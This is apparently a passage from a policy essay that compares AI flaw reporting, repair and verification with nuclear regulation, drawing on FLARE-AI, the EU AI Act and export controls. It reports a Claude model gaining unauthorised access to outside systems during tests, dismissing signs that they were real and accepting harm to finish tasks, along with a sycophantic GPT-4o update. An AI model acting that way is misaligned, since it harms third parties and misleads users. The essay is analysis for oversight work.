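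| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | A serious incident, such as one that causes death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, and less for deaths or disrupted infrastructure |

None of the three cases clearly meets any of these tests, though the flattering update might have met one if someone had shown that it led to a death. In nuclear terms, these laws cover accidents and a few severe near misses but leave out most precursors. One such precursor, the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, damaged no fuel but was the best warning anyone had of the accident at Three Mile Island.

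A shorter deadline would not have helped much in these cases, because most of the delay came before Anthropic understood what had happened. Neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour deadline would have begun while the company was treating complaints as ordinary variation. A duty to report unexplained patterns could start the deadline earlier but would also produce many false alarms.

Outsiders often notice flaws first. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems through which researchers and users can report flaws. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the group that to repair a flaw they need to know the model's version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a direct software connection or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name. The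 NRC's event reports are better in this respect, because they must give the manufacturer and model of a failed component.

Longpre and colleagues built a single form, FLARE-AI, to address these problems. It has up to 30 fields, including six required questions. Someone reporting a flaw can send the completed form to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once, in a machine-readable format. The design draws on advice from 49 experts and on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for flaw disclosure. Researchers have yet to establish how the form affects the number of people who report flaws or how fast companies repair them. The system is voluntary and does not format reports for regulators, so it would complement the legal duties.

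### Who could tell every deployer?

The NRC knows who owns each of the country's 94 operating reactors and can write to all the owners in a day. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI model. The developer knows its direct customers, and a cloud company knows who uses the model through its service. But a hospital may have bought a scheduling product without knowing which model it uses, and only the product's seller could pass on a warning. If the developer has released the model's weights, it may not know who is running them.

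*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would route reports by subscription. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity. Similarly, when a report names a model, FLARE-AI adds the relevant developers and coordinators to the list of recipients. Both schemes mainly send reports to developers and authorities. Subscriptions could be extended to deployers, and would then reach people running private copies if they knew which model they had and chose to sign up.

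Subscriptions would still work like the NRC's information notices, which don't show how many recipients checked for the fault. To match a bulletin more closely, the sender would ask each deployer in a critical field, such as hospitals or power grids, to reply with the version it uses, what the model controls and what staff will do if it fails. The sender would need a register of those deployments and the authority to demand an answer. These requirements would be excessive for a company that uses a model to draft newsletters.

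Publicising a weakness in a model may teach attackers how to exploit it, a risk the NRC seldom faces because a cracked weld doesn't get worse when the public reads about it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their system does not keep the reports. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

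Deployers also need to hear about changes to the model. A reactor owner decides when to install a new valve, but the developer of a hosted model can replace the shared model overnight. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. After rolling it back, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

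### Who could order a repair?

The US government showed that it could have a model withdrawn on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department later lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access began to return on 1 July.

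This was an efficient way to reach every deployment. The Commerce Department had to deal with only one company, because the models were hosted, whereas the NRC had to change the licence of every pressurized-water reactor in 2003 to require inspections of vessel heads. But a withdrawal affects safe uses as well as dangerous ones, because a government that can only switch a model on or off cannot distinguish between them. If the NRC finds a bad relay at 30 reactors, it can treat the four with a failed generator differently from the other 26.

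Export controls are also a poor substitute for the NRC's regulatory tools. They govern who may receive a technology, so they are not well suited to requesting information, securing a repair by an agreed date or checking the result. The law exempts decisions about export controls from most of the usual procedures for making and challenging federal rules, and no equivalent of the backfit rule requires the government to justify its demands.

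The reporting duties in SB 53 do not require a developer to fix the fault it reports. The EU's AI Act comes closer to the NRC's approach. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

After Anthropic's October report, the White House issued a directive telling AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Like a bulletin, the directive treated one company's problem as a possible problem for others.

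None of these powers would let a regulator retrieve released weights. A regulator could stop the developer from distributing a flawed model and ask large hosting companies to remove it, but private copies would keep running. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute similarly pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back the flattering update if GPT-4o had been an open model. The best available remedy would be a corrected version and a persuasive warning, and each user could ignore both. Testing before release therefore matters more for models whose weights will be released, much as it matters more to settle a design question before a reactor is built.

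### Who checks that the repair worked?

A developer can change a hosted model in hours, but the repair then reaches every user as quickly as the flaw did. The flattering update was also meant as an improvement, and OpenAI released it through the same channel it later used for the rollback. The rollback took about a day, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new problems.

Restoring an earlier version is the easiest repair to check, because people have already used that version and know its faults. Retraining is harder to check because it can change other behavior. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o to make better use of feedback, the model became less candid. Retraining a model to be less sycophantic could likewise make it needlessly blunt or change its health advice, and testing only for sycophancy would miss these effects.

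Anthropic's compiler bug shows that ordinary code can cause similar trouble. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround because the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025 they installed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. They undid the change for two models, Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September, the latter after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. Owners of steam generators had a comparable experience when they changed the water chemistry.

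Developers can limit the danger by trying a repair on a small share of traffic first, but detecting rare side effects takes a large trial. If a repair causes a new fault in one answer out of 10,000, a trial of 10,000 answers has about a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 answers, and someone must still recognise the fault. For a dangerous flaw, it may be better to switch off the affected function first and test the repair afterwards.

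Developers mostly check their own repairs. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new monitoring blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but engineers knew those cases in advance, and blocking behaviour they haven't seen is a harder test.

Preparing for an outside review can lead a developer to find incidents that its own search missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that this set contained a fourth incident. Staff found the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, before METR had examined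 anything.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is some evidence that the scan works, but a method that catches only 80 per cent of serious incidents would still find all four about 40 per cent of the time. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may have misread some situations in the same way as the models it reviewed. Dozens of plants made a similar mistake by relying on one set of test reports for Thermo-Lag.

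All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and was sometimes willing to do harm to complete a task. Fixing the connection alone would therefore have left part of the cause in place. Anthropic has given METR eight weeks, with the option of more, to investigate independently, and has allowed employees to share confidential information with it. This is closer to an NRC inspection than anything in the 2025 cases, although METR works under an agreement with Anthropic and cannot require a repair.

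### What the ranking formula misses

Nobody in the AI cases above proposed using the NRC's old ranking formula, which divides a repair's cost by the total harm it would prevent. The formula has a weakness that would matter more for an AI model than it did for reactors.

Suppose 1,000 deployments each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. In one case, the failures are independent because each deployment has its own defect. In the other, all 1,000 use one model with one flaw, and there is a 1 per cent chance that something triggers the flaw in all of them at once.

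| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none fails | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 per cent |
| Chance that more than 20 fail | About 0.15 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10^2000 | 1 per cent |

A $1 million repair that removes the risk for two years prevents an average of 20 failures in either case, at $50,000 per failure. The formula therefore gives both cases the same score, even though only the second can plausibly stop all 1,000 deployments at once.

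The difference between independent failures and a shared flaw matters most when deployments can cover for each other. Suppose each deployment sorts emergency calls for a different city, and neighbouring cities can take over the work of up to 50 that fail. If failures are independent, the chance that more than 50 will fail is far below one in a trillion, so the repair prevents almost no serious harm. If the shared flaw were triggered, 950 cities would have no cover. The flaw would cause an average of 9.5 uncovered failures a year, or 19 over two years, and the repair costs about $53,000 for each one it prevents.

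The formula suited reactors better because a shared defect there usually causes a failure only when a local event triggers it. A pipe break in Ohio doesn't break the same pipe in Georgia. The formula was weaker for events that hit several reactors at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

Some AI flaws behave more like the reactor defects. A tendency to submit forms carelessly would cause scattered failures, whenever a deployment encountered the wrong form. A bad update, however, can affect every user of a hosted model on the same day. An attacker could also turn scattered failures into simultaneous ones by sending the same harmful text to thousands of deployments. Longpre and colleagues note that some flaws affect many different models, in which case switching to another developer's model might not help.

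The formula's term for remaining life causes a second problem. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. If an analyst assumed the flawed version would run for ten weeks instead of two years, the same repair would prevent only about two failures, at a cost of more than $500,000 each, and the flaw would rank much lower. But the next version may inherit the flaw, so the analyst should estimate how long the flaw will last, which could be much longer than the life of any one version.

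Anyone who adapted the formula could keep the average and also report the largest number of deployments that one trigger could plausibly disable. That number would be uncertain too, but it would at least show the difference between ten failures a year and a thousand on one day, which the average hides.

### Is software security a better model?

There is a strong case for borrowing from software security instead of nuclear regulation, because software companies already deal with flaws shared by millions of computers. Researchers report a flaw privately, and a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University brings the affected companies together so they can prepare a repair before attackers learn the details. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same problem.

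This system is much faster than the NRC's generic issues programme, whose targets allow 7 to 14.5 years per issue. A model updated as often as GPT-4o was in its first year would go through at least 35 major updates in that time. The software system also handles thousands of suppliers that no agency has licensed. It would have suited the Claude faults of 2025, which came from a routing rule, a setting and a compiler. Longpre and colleagues compare AI flaw reporting with the software system and consider it decades behind. They want closer ties with the existing coordinators, which have begun to handle AI flaws.

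Software practice fits the other two cases less well. It was designed mainly for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, and ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 involved no attacker. Some companies' reporting programmes still make this distinction. Google, for instance, sends complaints about harmful content to a separate channel. Sycophancy is also a matter of degree, so people can disagree about whether a model has the flaw, and a repair may change behaviour that nobody complained about. Software fixes can have side effects too, but companies can usually identify the faulty code and test whether the fix removes the weakness.

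Software security also relies heavily on users to install repairs and seldom checks whether they have. That is tolerable for most uses of AI, particularly when the developer hosts the model and can install the repair itself. A city that uses a model to sort emergency calls is more like a reactor owner. It needs to know which model it depends on and what its staff will do if the model fails, and someone outside the city should check that the plan is realistic. The city would need these preparations even if the developer repaired the model quickly, because calls would keep coming in the meantime.
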